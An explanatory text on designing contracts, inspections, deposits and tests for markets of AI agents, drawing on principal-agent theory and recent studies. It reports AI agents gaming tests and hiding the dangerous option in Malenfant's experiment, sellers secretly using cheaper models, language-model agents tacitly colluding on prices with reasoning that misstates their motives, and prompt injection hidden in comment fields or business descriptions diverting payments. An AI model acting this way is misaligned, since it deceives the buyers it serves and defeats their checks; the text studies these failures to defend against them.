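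The centre searches thoroughly because it bears the whole difference between a good result and a bad one. It also bears all the risk and loses 17.5 on an unlucky search. In the dataset sale, similar terms would pay the seller 80 for a good file and charge it 20 for a bad one. These terms suit a seller that cares only about its average payoff and has the money to cover a loss.

A contractor that dislikes risk would demand a higher average reward for such a contract. The manager then has to find the cheapest rewards that would induce each level of effort and compare the profits. Kraus reports that monitoring effort directly, such as with a camera, adds nothing if the contractor is indifferent to risk and both sides see the result. It can help when the contractor dislikes risk. The dataset buyer has a different reason to inspect, because it can't see the result before it pays.

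#### When the contractor knows more

Suppose the seller's agent has seen the raw files and knows whether they are easy or hard to clean, while the buyer considers both equally likely. The buyer can order full cleaning, worth 100, or basic cleaning, worth 70, and can tell which one it received.

| Files | Cost of full cleaning | Cost of basic cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 25 |
| Hard | 60 | 35 |

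If the buyer offers 60 for full cleaning, every seller accepts and the buyer gains 40. It gains more by offering a choice of 50 for full cleaning or 35 for basic. A seller with hard files takes the basic job, because it would lose 10 on full cleaning. A seller with easy files earns 10 from either job, and a tiny bonus would make it choose full cleaning. The buyer then gains 50 from easy files and 35 from hard ones, an average of 42.5. If it knew which files were hard, it could average 50.

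Kraus warns that a menu works only if the buyer commits to it. Once the seller picks full cleaning, the buyer knows that the files are easy and could try to cut the price to 40. A seller that expects this will choose the basic job instead.

The manager's earnings also depend on when the contractor learns about the job. In another of Kraus's robot examples, the manager earns 6.75 on average if the contractor must choose its effort without knowing how the rubbish is spread. If the contractor finds out after signing, the manager earns 7.125, because the contractor no longer wastes effort where it makes no difference. If the contractor can also withdraw after finding out, the manager earns 6.875. A manager may therefore gain by signing the contract before sharing the details of the job, though a cautious contractor will ask for the right to withdraw.

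#### When the same agents meet repeatedly

Luck averages out over many jobs. Kraus describes a manager that compares the running total of results with what the agreed effort should have produced, and switches to harsher terms if the shortfall exceeds an allowance. The allowance grows more slowly than the number of jobs.

Suppose careful cleaning succeeds 90% of the time and careless cleaning never does. Over 100 jobs, the buyer accepts 80 or more successes. A seller that is always careful has less than one chance in a thousand of falling below 80. A seller that is careless on a fifth of its jobs averages 72 successes and will very probably fall below 80. After only ten jobs, the expected totals are 9 and 7.2, so the buyer can't reliably tell the two sellers apart.

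A seller that expects only two or three jobs can take less care after a lucky start, because its average result will still look good. Kraus proposes a contract for the whole series, in which the pay for later jobs also depends on earlier results.

#### When several contractors share the work

With two contractors, the manager can compare their results. If both do badly, the files were probably hard. Kraus describes contests that pay a larger prize to the contractor with the better result. These contests can make contractors work harder than the manager would ask them to if it could watch.

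Comparing contractors also gives them a reason to slack together. In one of Kraus's cases, it is an equilibrium for both contractors to work honestly, but also for both to produce little, and they prefer the second. One remedy is to let one contractor signal that the other is cheating, with payments that make the signal worthwhile only if it is true. If the contractors can see each other's effort, the manager can ask one to report on both and pay the other to challenge false reports.

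Sometimes the manager sees only the contractors' combined result, as when two robots load the same truck. It can then make their pay depend on the total reaching a target. But if luck also affects the total, a contractor that did its part may go unpaid.

### Inspections and deposits

When faults show too late to affect payment, the buyer can inspect some deliveries before it pays. Suppose it inspects with probability q, an inspection always reveals careless work, and a seller that fails loses its pay of 80 and a deposit D. Careful work earns the seller 20. Careless work earns it 60 without an inspection and loses it 20 + D with one, so its average payoff is

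60 − q(80 + D).

Being careful is at least as good if this is no more than 20, which means

q(80 + D) ≥ 40.

The next table assumes that each inspection costs the buyer 15.

| Deposit | Share of jobs to inspect | Average inspection cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| 120 | 1/5 | 3 |
| 320 | 1/10 | 1.5 |

A deposit of 120 therefore saves the buyer 4.5 per job, but a small honest seller may not have 120 to lock up. Very large deposits also make wrong verdicts more serious. With a deposit of 320, one wrong verdict costs an honest seller 400, which equals its profit from 20 jobs.

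Real inspections are imperfect. If an inspector misses a quarter of careless jobs and wrongly fails 5% of careful ones, careless jobs fail inspection only 70 percentage points more often than careful ones. With a deposit of 120, the buyer then has to inspect about 29% of jobs instead of 20%, and wrong verdicts cost an honest seller an average of 2.9 per job.

The buyer also has to keep inspecting even if it never finds a problem. If the threat works, the seller's agent always works carefully, and each inspection looks like a waste of 15. But once the seller's agent notices that inspections have stopped, carelessness becomes profitable again. Ordinary code can choose which jobs to inspect at random after delivery, so that neither agent can skip or predict an inspection.

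Forfeited deposits shouldn't go to the buyer, because a buyer that falsely rejected a good file would then save 80, collect 120 and still have the data. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists false reports of failure among the threats to markets of agents. It suggests counting work as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and puts up a deposit equal to the seller's. If automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides what happens to the money.

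### Checking the inspector

An inspector can take bribes. If the deposit is 120, a careless seller facing inspection would pay up to 200 for a pass. A larger deposit lets the buyer inspect less often, but it also increases the bribe a careless seller would pay. Choosing the inspector at random after delivery makes it harder to arrange a bribe in advance.

An inspector can also hide a lack of effort. If sellers are nearly always careful, an inspector that passes everything unread will nearly always be right. The buyer can expose it by occasionally submitting a file with known faults. Suppose the inspector receives 15 per inspection, a proper check costs it 10, and it loses its fee and a deposit of 85 when it passes a planted file. Skipping checks will then lose it more than it saves, on average, if more than a tenth of the files are planted. The planted files must look like ordinary deliveries,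 or the inspector will check only those.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a seller may use prompt injection against the AI systems that verify its work, for instance by using a comment field to hide an instruction to approve the file. A language model might follow that instruction, but a script that counts duplicates can't, so the buyer should use scripts for every check that a script can do.

### What a language-model agent can hide

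A language-model agent's effort depends largely on which model does the work and how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, it may use. The buyer usually sees neither. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out that many contracts for AI work charge by the token, which gives the agent a reason to write needlessly long answers. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add that the agent may also overthink easy problems or secretly use a cheaper model.

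They study a contract that instead pays the agent a share of the value of the result. With model m, the quality of the result after x tokens is

quality = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the best the model can do and k is how quickly it gets there. Each extra token adds less than the one before, so the agent stops when its share of the improvement no longer covers the cost of the token. A larger share buys more tokens, and at some threshold it also makes the better model worth its higher cost.

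Sreenivas and Larson fitted the formula to small open models, adding a start-up period in which tokens produce no correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller of two Llama models could reach 50% accuracy, and the larger, which cost four times as much per token, could reach 82%. The formula predicted a threshold share of 37%. By their formulas, a buyer who settles for the small model does best by paying 14%, which gets 43% accuracy and leaves the buyer 37 points of value. Paying 37% gets about 70% accuracy and leaves the buyer 45 points, so the more generous contract is better for the buyer too.

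A learning algorithm that chose the model and token budget by trial and error switched at 41%, close to the prediction. But the main model assumes the buyer can measure quality for free. In the dataset sale, the buyer would have to combine the share with inspections.

### Do payments move the agent or its owner?

All these calculations assume that whoever chooses the effort cares about the money. Offering a language model money seems to do little. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Promising pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. Nobody actually paid the models, and those with adjustable reasoning effort were already set to a high level, so they may have had little extra effort to give.

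*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Mistral 7B, a small model, was promised money, its rating of its own motivation rose from 81 to 85 but its performance fell by about 2%. Threatening it with a loss made its answers 4% longer without significantly changing their quality. So when a seller's agent says the deposit has made it more careful, its statement is poor evidence that it is.

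However, models can respond strongly to payoffs that are part of an explicit choice. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let an agent either take a reward of 0.35 for its own task or pay a fee to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. Uncovering the hazard won the team a prize of 1, and the agent received a set share of it. The agent therefore gained by helping only if its share was more than 0.35 plus the fee.

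GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never helping just below the threshold and always helping just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near the threshold, but Opus still helped in 46.3% of the decisions where it lost by helping. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of such decisions, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

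A model that works carefully without any incentive in one setting can save its effort in another. In a fuller version of the game, where the other agents were also models, Fable 5 helped in 55.6% of cases when the fee was zero but in only 5.6% when it was 0.15. The buyer also may not know which model the seller uses.

Belotti and colleagues tested whether a model would do a task better for money, while Malenfant tested which of two actions a model would choose. A deposit is more likely to work by influencing choices, including the owner's, than by making the model perform better. An owner who loses 200 has a reason to buy a better model, allow more tokens or tell the agent to check for duplicates. The deposit should therefore come from the owner's money, and the owner should receive the inspection results. If the agent sets its own token budget, its instructions should include the penalty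 as a cost, because it may otherwise save tokens at its owner's expense.

### Passing work down a chain

The seller's agent may hire another agent for part or all of the job. The contract net already allowed this, since a contractor could divide its task and become the manager of the pieces. If a manager cancelled a contract, the contractor also had to cancel its subcontracts. Smith's nodes had a common goal, so he didn't have to decide who would pay for a subcontractor's mistake.

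Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent be responsible to whoever hired it for all the work it accepted, including work it passed to others. If the subcontractor spoils the dataset, the buyer claims from the seller, and the seller claims from the subcontractor. For very long chains, they suggest points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

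Subcontractors need to face the penalties too. Suppose the seller hands the whole cleaning job to a subcontractor for 65, and the subcontractor's costs are also 60 for careful work and 20 for careless work. The buyer inspects a fifth of jobs, which deters the seller because it has 200 at stake. If the subcontractor risks only its pay, carelessness saves it 40 but costs it 13 on average. It would have to put up a deposit of 135 to have 200 at stake as well. Otherwise the seller must do its own inspections or absorb the losses.

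Under the proposal, an agent may pass on only the access that a subtask needs, so permissions should shrink at each step. If the seller can read and edit one folder, it might let the subcontractor read only the address column until Thursday. An attacker who took over the subcontractor would get only the addresses. If any agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel access all the way down the chain.

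*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a signed credential that could carry such limits. The credential records the human owner responsible for the agent, what the agent may do, and for how long. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires automatically, but Alice can revoke it earlier.

Information has to travel both ways, so the buyer's definition of a duplicate must reach the agent that does the cleaning. If each of four handovers has a 95% chance of preserving it, the chance that it arrives intact is about 81%. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents will pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, even if it no longer fits what the principal wanted. They want agents to question ambiguous requests instead.

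As finished work returns up the chain of agents, each agent checks the work of the one it hired and signs a report. The buyer checks the seller's own work and whether the seller properly verified the work it subcontracted. The proposal's sample report gives a subtask a quality score of 0.87, which means little unless the buyer knows what the seller measured. The seller may also want to keep its subcontractor secret, so an outside auditor may have to certify the seller's checks.

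Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating only work that somebody can verify, and splitting a task further if nobody can. Splitting helps with counting duplicates, but it may not help with judging whether the cleaned dataset suits the buyer's purpose. They also note that contracts and checks can cost more than a small task is worth. They propose their framework without testing it experimentally, so they don't measure how well these rules work together.

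### Choosing the terms

A buyer has to decide what to pay for, how much to check and how many contractors to hire. Each choice can fail in a way that shows up in the records.

| Choice | Suits | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by result | work the buyer can judge before paying | files pass the test but fail in use, or sellers refuse hard files |
| Pay by effort | exploratory work where luck matters most | bills rise and quality doesn't |
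| Check every job | cheap checks or very costly faults | the inspector passes planted faults |
| Check at random | sellers that respond to deposits | later faults are common in unchecked jobs |
| One contractor | small or specialised jobs | the price rises and nobody else can take over |
| Two contractors | large jobs the buyer can divide | both make the same mistakes |

Paying by result can reward a seller for satisfying the test without doing the work. In another of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic method rewrote agents' instructions to raise their scores. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents paying to uncover hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had learned that the dangerous option was the one that looked best. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A seller's agent could similarly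 learn that the buyer only counts rows, so the buyer should vary its tests.

Random checks deter a seller that chooses to be careless, but not one whose software is faulty. Suppose a check costs 15 and the buyer gets back the 80 it paid when it finds a fault. The refund alone then justifies checking a job if the chance of a fault is above 15/80, or about 19%. Below that, the buyer can check just enough jobs to keep the seller careful.

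If two sellers each cleaned the whole dataset, it would cost them at least 120 in total, more than the result is worth. The buyer can instead give each seller 55% of the rows, so that both receive the same tenth of the dataset, without telling them which rows they share. Carefully cleaning that tenth a second time costs about 6. If the two versions of a shared row differ, at least one seller made a mistake.

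Agreement between the sellers is weaker evidence, because two careless sellers that return the rows unchanged will also agree. The buyer should therefore include some errors with known corrections in the rows it sends to both. It should also ask both sellers which models and subcontractors they use, since their results aren't independent if they send the rows to the same third agent.

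## Testing the system and watching it in use

Protections that work on their own can fail when combined. If escrow releases the buyer's money two days after delivery and the inspector needs three days, every careless seller gets paid before the inspection is finished, even though the escrow and the inspector both work as designed. A marketplace operator, or a company that lets its agent trade, therefore has to test the whole system before real agents enter it.

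### Building the test

If all the agents in a test run on the same model with the same instructions, they may cooperate, or make the same mistakes, in ways that competitors' agents would not. Testers should therefore mix models and give each agent a separate owner, its own goal and a fallback that the other agents don't know about.

The tester can then add three troublesome sellers to the dataset market. A self-interested seller works carelessly whenever that pays more. A hostile seller earns a bonus for every dataset it spoils. A faulty seller works carefully, but a bug drops a column from every tenth file. The test shows whether deposits deter the self-interested seller, access limits contain the hostile one and automatic checks catch the faulty one's bad files. Adding the sellers one at a time and comparing the results with the same market without them helps the tester trace each loss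 to its cause.

Four figures are worth recording in every run: how many negotiations end in agreement, the joint gain, the loss of the worst-off participant, and the number of deals that leave someone below their fallback. Suppose 20 buyers each prepay 80 for each of five jobs. If all the work is careful, each buyer gains 100 and the joint gain is 4,000. If one buyer gets five careless jobs, it loses 400. Every negotiation still ends in agreement and the joint gain falls only to 3,700, so those two figures barely reflect the loss.

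Testers can spot when an agent accepts a deal worse than its fallback because they assigned the fallbacks. People running a real marketplace seldom know them, so this mistake is much easier to find before launch.

An agent that misunderstands the rules can look selfish or hostile. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets of four experts and four consumers. It avoids this problem by using GPT-5.1, which correctly answers every comprehension question about the instructions.

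### How many clean runs are enough

If a failure has probability f in each run, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when f is about 1%, so 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs gives approximately the same limit. Twenty such runs show only that the rate is below about 14%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

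A failure rate of 1% may still be too high. Over 100 jobs, it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. That is tolerable on ordinary jobs, where each failure costs the buyer 80, but it may not be on jobs where a failure exposes the buyer's customer records.

Three hundred deals in one market don't count as 300 runs, because the same agents respond to the same prices and messages throughout. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a study of pricing agents, found that different stretches of a run closely resembled each other, and so treated each 200-round market as a single observation.

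The arithmetic also applies only to the behaviour tested. Three hundred clean runs against a seller that lies about its costs don't show how the system would handle a seller that hides instructions in its messages. Since a hostile agent will look for whatever the tester left out, part of the budget should go to testing against attackers that can change tactics after each failed attempt. These tests don't yield a failure rate, but each successful attack identifies something to fix. The tester also has to repeat the tests whenever an owner switches to another model.

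### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete published test of this kind, a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers, and service agents sold on behalf of businesses. An assistant could search for businesses, message them, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times, using invented Mexican restaurants and invented contractors as the businesses.

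A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant didn't know which restaurants had these features or what they charged, so it had to ask. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' usual price to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the items usually cost $20, a suitable meal for $18 gave the customer a gain of $22, while a $16 meal without outdoor seating meant a loss of $16.

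Bansal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with smaller open models. With an ordinary search tool, the leading companies' models got better results for customers than either choosing at random among businesses that sold the right items or choosing the cheapest of those businesses without checking the other requirements. When the researchers instead gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible gain. Evidently the conversations between agents worked well, and much of the earlier shortfall came from searching.

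When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

The researchers also let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although Gemini had some trouble with the more aggressive hidden instructions. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

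All the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. In most cases, this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, took the first proposal every time in some conditions, so a test of resistance to manipulation would not have revealed this weakness.

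Taking the first offer hurts the buyer only if a later one is better. If one seller asks 80 for the dataset job and another asks 70 a minute later, a buyer's agent that accepts the first offer pays 10 more than necessary, and sellers learn to invest in speed rather than quality. To prevent this, ordinary code can hold all offers until a deadline and then show them to the agent together. The tester can check the result by having the same sellers reply in a different order each time.

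The simulated market was static, so agents didn't learn from earlier purchases and businesses couldn't build a reputation. The data were synthetic, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### What later simulations found

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments with language models in place of people, using a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when these meet. The agents' prices moved more slowly than people's do towards the level that balances supply and demand, or did not approach it at all, and the agents realised fewer of the possible gains from trade. Behaviour varied considerably between model families, and between buyers and sellers.

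*Market-Bench* (2026) put 20 agents in a market with eight types of item for six time steps. It concludes that models may do well on isolated tasks but still struggle to manage their stock and their market position at the same time. Its buyers don't remember earlier purchases, so it can't test whether a seller that cheats loses business later.

These results suggest that a market designed for people may work less well with agents, though they don't show that newer models have the same weakness for first offers. An operator should also test whether a familiar auction format produces the right price, rather than assume it does.

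### The opposite failure: too much trust

An agent that distrusts everyone makes few deals, so designers may want to raise trust until the work runs smoothly. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how this can lead agents to reveal more than a task requires. In 1,488 conversations, one agent asked another, which held sensitive information, for help with a task. In one case, a project manager's agent needed only the total cost of a team, but the other agent could also reveal names and individual salaries.

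Xu and colleagues set the second agent's trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often it revealed more than the task required. They also tried two defences. One split the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent to coach the one holding the information and check its answers.

| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
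|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, split information | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, split information | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Both defences helped when trust was high, but the agents still revealed too much in more than a third of conversations. At low trust, splitting the information did worse than no defence, partly because it required extra messages, which the strict measure counted as slight exposure. Urgent or unexpected requests led to more exposure (41%) than openly malicious ones (20%), probably because obvious attacks are easier to recognise.

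Xu and colleagues report that task success also rose with trust. Their evidence is weaker here, because the success rates they quote for Llama are the same as its exposure rates. Some of the rise in exposure also came from the experiment's design, since the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it added. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trust earned through good work has the same effect.

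Still, it identifies a mistake that designers can avoid. An estimate that the seller works carefully 95% of the time is a good reason to prepay, but not to hand over the customers' names when the job needs only their addresses.

### Permissions that depend on trust

In October, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, proposed a way to stop an agent from gaining access just by being agreeable. Their system keeps five trust scores for each agent, for its accuracy, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its accountability to others and the rules that govern it. Each score counts failures more heavily than successes. If an agent passes a share r of the checks and each failure counts three times as much as a success, the score settles at

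r / (r + 3(1 − r)).

An agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores 0.125. These scores are deliberately pessimistic, so a seller would now have to be careful roughly 92% of the time to reach the buyer's threshold of 0.8 for prepaying.

A low score for accuracy also reduces the scores that depend on it. An agent that passes 93% of its behaviour checks scores 0.82 for behaviour. If that score depends fully on accuracy, and accuracy has fallen to 0.125, the usable score is 0.82 × 0.125 = 0.10. The system then averages the five scores, giving the lowest the most weight. An agent keeps a permission only while this average, and any individual scores the permission requires, stay above set thresholds. The system recalculates after every interaction.

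Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent can't make up for a serious failure in accuracy by behaving well. In their simulation, an agent passed about 90% of its checks for 80 interactions, and then its accuracy dropped to 30% while its behaviour stayed good. The system withdrew the agent's permission after 3.1 interactions on average. A system that checked only behaviour would have left the permission in place.

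The simulation followed a single artificial agent and used no language model. It didn't measure how often honest agents lose permissions by mistake, which is a risk when failures count triple. The proof also assumes that every score has an informative check behind it. In the dataset sale, faults show only later, so the buyer's agent might pay for several more bad jobs before its checks begin to fail. The method is better suited to controlling access to files and payments than to judging work whose quality nobody can see yet.

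### How one wrong message spreads

Trust between agents also lets errors spread. Suppose agent A receives a bad dataset, mistakes it for a good one and tells B, C and D that the seller is careful. B and C pass this on to D without saying where they heard it. If D gives all three reports full weight, it counts A's mistake three times. The beta formula then raises D's trust in the seller from 0.5 to 0.8, and D prepays. If each message had named its original source, D would have counted only one report, and its trust would have risen only to 0.67.

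How far an error spreads depends on how readily agents repeat what they hear. If each agent that believes a false message tells three others, and each of those has a 50% chance of believing and repeating it, every believer creates 1.5 more on average. After four rounds, about 13 agents have believed it. If the chance is only 30%, each believer creates 0.9 more, and the message dies out after an average of ten agents have believed it.

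Having several agents in a chain check for errors helps only if each agent does its own check. If each of four agents has an independent 30% chance of catching an error, the error gets past all four 24% of the time. If the last three rely on the first agent's check, the error gets past 70% of the time.

Mao and colleagues trace 12 routes by which a failure in one part of an agent system can cause harm in another. For example, an instruction hidden in a tool's output can mislead the model's reasoning and cause an unauthorised payment, which may breach financial rules. They consider some of these routes speculative because few confirmed cases exist.

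A tester can measure how a false claim spreads among agents by planting a harmless one that includes an invented name, such as the name of a cleaning standard that doesn't exist. The tester can then search the logs for that name to see how many agents repeated the claim, how many acted on it and which one finally questioned it. The test should run longer than a single exchange, because a claim can take time to spread, as the grading trick did among DeepMind's agents.

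### High prices without an agreement

Buyers can also lose in a market where every agent is accurate and keeps its promises. Suppose two sellers can each clean datasets carefully at a cost of 60 per job. If they compete for every job, the price falls towards 60. If both ask 90 and get half the jobs, each earns an average of 15 per job. A seller that cuts its price to 89 gets every job and earns 29 on each, until the other responds. If the other responds after one job by charging 60 from then on, the first seller gains 14 once and loses 15 on every later job. Keeping the price at 90 is better if the seller values each job at least about half as much as the one before.

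This mechanism also gives a seller a reason to work carefully for a regular customer, but here it harms the customer. The sellers don't need to discuss prices, because each can see what the other charges. With five sellers, each earns an average of only 6 per job at a price of 90, so undercutting is more tempting. They will keep to that price only if the next job counts at least about 0.8 as much to them as this one.

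Programs can learn to behave this way by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. Their programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

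Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of agents to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price for a single round. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-term profit again than when they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

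To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some of the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so fear of a price war was at least part of the cause. In a later version (August 2026), they report that the main results still hold with GPT-5.2.

#### When high prices break down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers to see what would lower prices. Patient agents were instructed to maximise long-term profit, while short-sighted agents prioritised immediate profit.

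| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Adding a third seller didn't help, but having five nearly removed the problem. Differences in patience and data also weakened it. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

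These sellers ran on open DeepSeek models, and Lee's experiment shows how much the choice of model matters. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies in markets with four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05, the monopoly price, to maximize profit. The last column shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured.

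| Four sellers running on | Average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The DeepSeek sellers ended 13% above the competitive price, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four sellers. The Claude sellers ended more than 40% above it, so a marketplace can't rely on the number of sellers alone to keep prices competitive. GPT's figure was negative, but buyers still didn't do well, because its prices drifted so high that customers left. The sellers lost profit too.

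Mixing models isn't a dependable remedy either. Across all of Lee's markets, sellers captured 31% of the extra profit when the models were mixed and 40% when every seller used the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini always opened at 3.00, which helped keep prices high in many of the markets it joined, but it earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that priced just below it. So an investigator who looks for the seller with the largest profit may miss the one that raised the price.

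How an owner deploys a model also affects how it behaves. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw all past prices and named a new price every round kept prices high against copies of themselves. When agents instead received summaries of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for 25 rounds at a time, prices moved towards the competitive level. But when an agent that saw all past prices faced one that didn't, prices could still stay above cost. Hiding competitors' prices may help, but it doesn't guarantee competitive prices.

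### Why price collusion is hard to detect

Under competition law, investigators generally look for an agreement, and here the sellers have made none. Their records contain only prices, which may have innocent explanations. If all five sellers of data cleaning raise their price from 70 to 80, they may be avoiding competition, or their shared model provider may have raised its fees.

Language-model agents often write down their reasoning, but searching it for suspicious words would have flagged the wrong sellers in Lee's experiment. DeepSeek used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of its notes, although markets with only DeepSeek sellers had the lowest prices of the four uniform markets. GPT used such words in 0.1% of its notes, and its uniform markets had the highest prices.

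Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the reasoning of nine models with what drove their prices. In markets with two or three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, but still charged more than the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept prices highest and openly described its aim as cooperative, though in the three-seller markets it also named influences that its prices didn't reflect. Reading Claude's reasoning could therefore expose the collusion, but an auditor who treats accurate reasoning as a sign of good conduct would pass GPT-5 despite its high prices.

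Lee and Park recommend auditing prices, which requires data from the whole market and may not identify who is responsible. They also suggest testing how an agent responds to hypothetical moves by its competitors. A marketplace could do this by showing a copy of each seller's agent a rival's price cut to 65 and checking whether it competes, ignores the cut or punishes it. An agent that recognises the test may behave differently.

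The marketplace platform can also take part in collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents. Buying agents' habit of accepting the first offer would be an obvious bias to exploit. A platform could charge sellers for faster message delivery, and sellers would pay because the earliest offers win jobs. Both would profit at the buyer's expense, so the people who audit prices should not work for the platform.

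#### Remedies

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in markets with two DeepSeek sellers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not all of them to the competitive level. Charging sellers the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to that level. Adding an active third seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for three sellers. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* similarly found that outside enforcement reduced collusion between its agents, while a ban in the prompt did not.

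Damages should grow with the overcharge. If the marketplace catches one overcharge in four, it has to set damages at four times the excess to remove the profit. That comes to 20 for a seller who added 5 to the price and 120 for one who added 30, so a fixed fine of 40 would be wrong for both. To calculate the excess, the marketplace has to know the competitive price, which is easy in a simulation and difficult in practice.

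A new seller doesn't need such an estimate, but it must be able to do the work. In the dataset sale, a careless seller with costs of 20 could push the price below 60 and drive out careful sellers. Garra's experiments cost about $100 in total, so a marketplace can afford to try these remedies on its own agents first.

### What to record and when to stop trading

Once real agents enter, the operator loses the tester's knowledge of fallbacks, costs and motives, and has to look for trouble in the records.

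| Record | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Every offer, its price and its arrival time | first offers win although later ones are better | hold offers until a deadline |
| The owner, model and version behind each agent | a change of version | return to small jobs and repeat the tests |
| The source of each important claim | several decisions rest on one unchecked message | suspend those deals until someone checks it |
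| Inspection results and later faults | three failures in 50 jobs | stop prepaying |
| All sellers' prices and known costs | prices rise together and costs don't | bring in another seller and investigate |
| The data and permissions each agent receives | an agent obtains data its job doesn't need | stop that agent at once |

The limit of three failures in 50 jobs suits an agent whose failure rate in tests is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, about one batch in 70 would have three or more failures by chance. At 5%, nearly half of all batches would. Waiting for a larger batch would give fewer false alarms but let more bad jobs through.

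Some events should be impossible if the protections work, so a single case justifies stopping. Examples are a payment above the limit set in code, a password in a message to another agent, or a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the verified seller. The operator should then assume the protection has failed and suspend every agent that relies on it.

Ordinary code, not a model, should carry out the stop. It should block new deals, withdraw temporary permissions and keep the logs, but leave money already in escrow subject to the agreed rules. Otherwise a seller could escape a contract by triggering an alarm. When trading resumes, the agent can begin at what Mao and colleagues call the supervised level, where it completes approved types of transaction within strict limits and a person decides on exceptions.
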